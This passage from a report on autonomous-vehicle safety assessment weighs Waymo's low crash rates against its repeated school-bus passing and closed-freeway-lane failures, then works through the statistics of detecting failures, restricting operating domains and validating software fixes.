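| Only those a reasonable person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The top row compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only those human crashes that were reported to the police, which is unfair to Waymo. The middle row is the most sensible, though it relies on judgement. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the "clearly" cases, 42% of the "might" cases and 16% of the rest.

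The comparison also depends on which roads are included. The study excluded freeways, where Waymo did not then operate without a driver. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The study had no mileage data by speed limit, so it could not adjust for this difference. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the overall ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate only slightly, to about 0.33.

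Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the average human driver does not by itself make a deployment "safe". They also note that injury comparisons favour Waymo because 31 of the 64 vehicles were empty, so fewer people could be injured.

There is little evidence on the outcomes that matter most at a crossing. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, so Waymo's rate for such crashes could be anywhere from 3% to 169% of the human rate. The study found no fatal crashes, but at the human rate there would have been only about one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that autonomous vehicles match the human death rate, and even 271 million miles falls just short of that.

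The study also depends on mileage that Waymo chose to publish, and other companies publish little or none. IIHS president David Harkey, quoted in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the current data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, argued that people should judge these vehicles by data from millions of miles instead of overreacting to a viral video. That is good advice for estimating overall crash risk, but the IIHS data end in December 2024, before either of the two repeated failures described next.

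### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on while children might still be crossing, because the cars wrongly inferred that they were in the way. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem came from a feature meant to stop the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it arose only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour.

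The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped and then drove around the front of a bus, near students getting off. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already.

Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company called its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. By then, Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes. According to The Robot Report, the district said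 five of them came after Waymo promised that software updates would solve the problem.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the American accident investigators, describes another incident, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

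This was the same hazardous scenario with a different cause. Correcting the car's inference about blocking the bus could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. An assessor checking the fix should therefore count every illegal pass, whatever caused it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) includes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, and adds that NHTSA marked the total count as confidential.

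The later incidents show that the update did not end illegal passing, but it may still have lowered the failure rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If Waymo's cars met six times as many stopped buses after the fix, even an 80% drop in the failure rate would leave most incidents in the later period. NHTSA would need the number of buses the cars met in each period to measure any improvement.

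### Closed freeway lanes

The other sequence began in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also filed by Waymo, the company's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Its recall filing of 2 July covered 3,871 vehicles.

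The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department also cited a car that appeared to try to bypass a police traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

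According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide a week later. On 20 November it announced a recall over closed lanes and another over intersections where people direct traffic. The company called the recalls standard steps in its approach to safety and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November it was still developing a permanent fix for closed lanes.

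Press reports disagree about the size of the November recall. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles, as does Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the official figure for the July filing and was probably attributed to the November recall by mistake. The larger number is plausible because the November recall also covers Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system.

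### How both records can be true

A fleet can crash rarely and still be unreliable at one kind of decision. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations fell within about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles, so it had less than one citation per million miles.

Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles. The fleet would have met 1,400 buses in that time and failed at about one in 120, more than 80 times the shuttle's target rate. The true rate could be higher, because police do not see every violation.

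If one illegal pass in 100 hit a child, the crash rate would rise from 1.28 per million miles by less than 0.01, or under 1%. Nobody could detect that change in the overall figures, but at two million miles a week it would mean nearly one injured child a year.

The crash record is evidence that replacing average human driving with Waymo's reduces crashes, and on the roads studied, in those cities and years, it very probably did. The bus and freeway incidents concern whether the decision function can be relied on for particular demands, and the evidence that it can is poor. A passenger could reasonably trust the car on a Phoenix street even though a road worker near a closed lane had good reason not to.

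Because the cars share software, their repeated failures are also more worrying than the same number of mistakes by unrelated drivers. When seven cars enter closed lanes on one day, the next car with the same software may well do so too. But unlike correcting one human driver, which leaves the others unchanged, one good software fix can prevent many of these failures because they share a cause.

### When to reopen the assessment

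Counting failures is a slow way to detect a problem. A shuttle that exactly meets its target misses one yield a year on average and has an 8% chance of missing three or more in a given year. If the operator reopened the assessment only after three missed yields in a year, a shuttle missing yields at three times the target rate would go undetected in 42% of years.

The operator should therefore investigate every missed yield and reopen the assessment after any of these events:

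- two failures with the same apparent cause, even if the total is within the target;
- any event that the safety case ruled out, such as the shuttle exceeding its speed limit beside a parked van;
- a change in the mix of demands, for instance if low visibility rises above about 5% of them;
- a change to the software, sensors, route or remote-support procedures;
- an outside report of a failure that the operator's own monitoring missed.

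The last event matters because it casts doubt on every count the operator has made, including the counts of zero.

### When to restrict the operating domain

Restricting the operating domain is usually quicker than repairing the software. When Waymo's cars had trouble with flooded roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy, according to a recall acknowledgement from NHTSA (2026).

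A restriction has to depend on a condition that the system or its operator can recognise. Telling Waymo's cars to avoid construction zones would not have been enough, because the cars sometimes failed to recognise those zones. The ban on freeway driving was much broader, but the cars could follow it reliably. If the shuttle missed people in fog, the operator could use a visibility sensor to decide when to suspend the service. If it missed people in dark coats, the operator would have no such condition to separate safe approaches from dangerous ones, and might have to stop the service at night or altogether.

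Based on the IIHS figures, suspending Waymo's whole service would probably cause more crashes, because its passengers would go back to human drivers. This is a serious argument against a full suspension over one fault. It is a weaker argument against a short suspension around school buses, since schools know their routes and pick-up times and few journeys would be affected. The narrower suspension seems to have been the better choice until Waymo had good evidence that its fix worked.

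When an operator imposes a restriction, the assessor should set the condition for lifting it at the same time. Otherwise, commercial pressure can lead the operator to lift the restriction once it has released an update, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause. In the spring Waymo decided for itself when its cars could return to freeways, but in November California made their return to its freeways depend on evidence presented to the state.

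### Checking a fix

The developer should first replay the logged failure with the old software. If the failure does not recur, the replay is missing something and cannot test the new version. Once the failure recurs, the developer can run the new version on the same approach and on variations that nobody used while designing the fix.

The next step is to test decisions that the fix was not meant to affect. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its vehicles predicted other road users' behaviour, but the harm appeared in an existing feature. Tests limited to the changed code could easily have missed it.

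Finally, the developer needs new encounters with the situation that caused the failure. If cars used to fail at about one stopped bus in 100, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 1,000 requires 2,995 encounters without a failure. Under the earlier assumption of one bus per 10,000 miles, that is about 30 million miles, or 15 weeks at two million miles a week. Waymo filed its recall 23 days after finishing the update. By then its cars would have met about 660 buses. Even if they had handled every bus correctly, this would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 220. Staging encounters with a parked bus would be faster, provided that the tests also cover the remote workers.

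### How much evidence survives an update

Discarding every old result after each release is safe but expensive, while keeping them all assumes that nothing important changed. Salako and Muhammad cite two papers by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on approaches between these extremes. One uses safe operation before a change to support claims about the changed system, assuming the change was an improvement. The other also includes prior confidence that the system has no faults, and finds that earlier operation can strengthen a claim when new data are scarce.

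A simpler calculation shows how much depends on confidence in the update. Suppose 8,300 failure-free demands have raised the assessor's confidence in the shuttle from 90% to 95%. As before, a good shuttle fails once in 100,000 demands and a bad one just over once in 10,000. The developer then releases an update with some chance of having made a good shuttle bad. In the worst case, this doubt comes straight off the 95%:

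| Chance that the update did harm | Confidence after the update | Failure-free demands needed to regain 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 2,100 |
| 2% | 93% | 4,000 |
| 5% | 90% | 8,300 |
| 10% | 85% | 13,400 |

A 5% doubt about an update cancels the confidence gained from the first 8,300 demands, and the fleet takes about ten months to meet that many again. If the developer released an update every two months, the assessor could maintain 95% confidence only if the doubt about each update was below about 0.8%.

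To justify such a small doubt, the developer could replay all the logged demands on the new version and have reviewers examine each one where the decision differs. This checks the new version against thousands of real situations. However, the people in a recording cannot react to the new version, so replay becomes less reliable once the shuttle moves differently than it did in the log.

Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, the month before the release that caused the school-bus failures. Those miles were driven by earlier versions, so they gave no assurance about how the new version would respond to a stopped school bus.

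After a software update, evidence about the street is more likely to remain valid than evidence about the software. The shuttle's assessor can usually keep the sightline measurements, the braking tests and the footage showing how often pedestrians step out. But some of this evidence can become outdated if the new version drives differently. For instance, if the shuttle approached the crossing faster, fewer pedestrians might jump clear after a missed yield, and the assessor would need to recheck the assumption that only one in ten missed yields ends in a collision.
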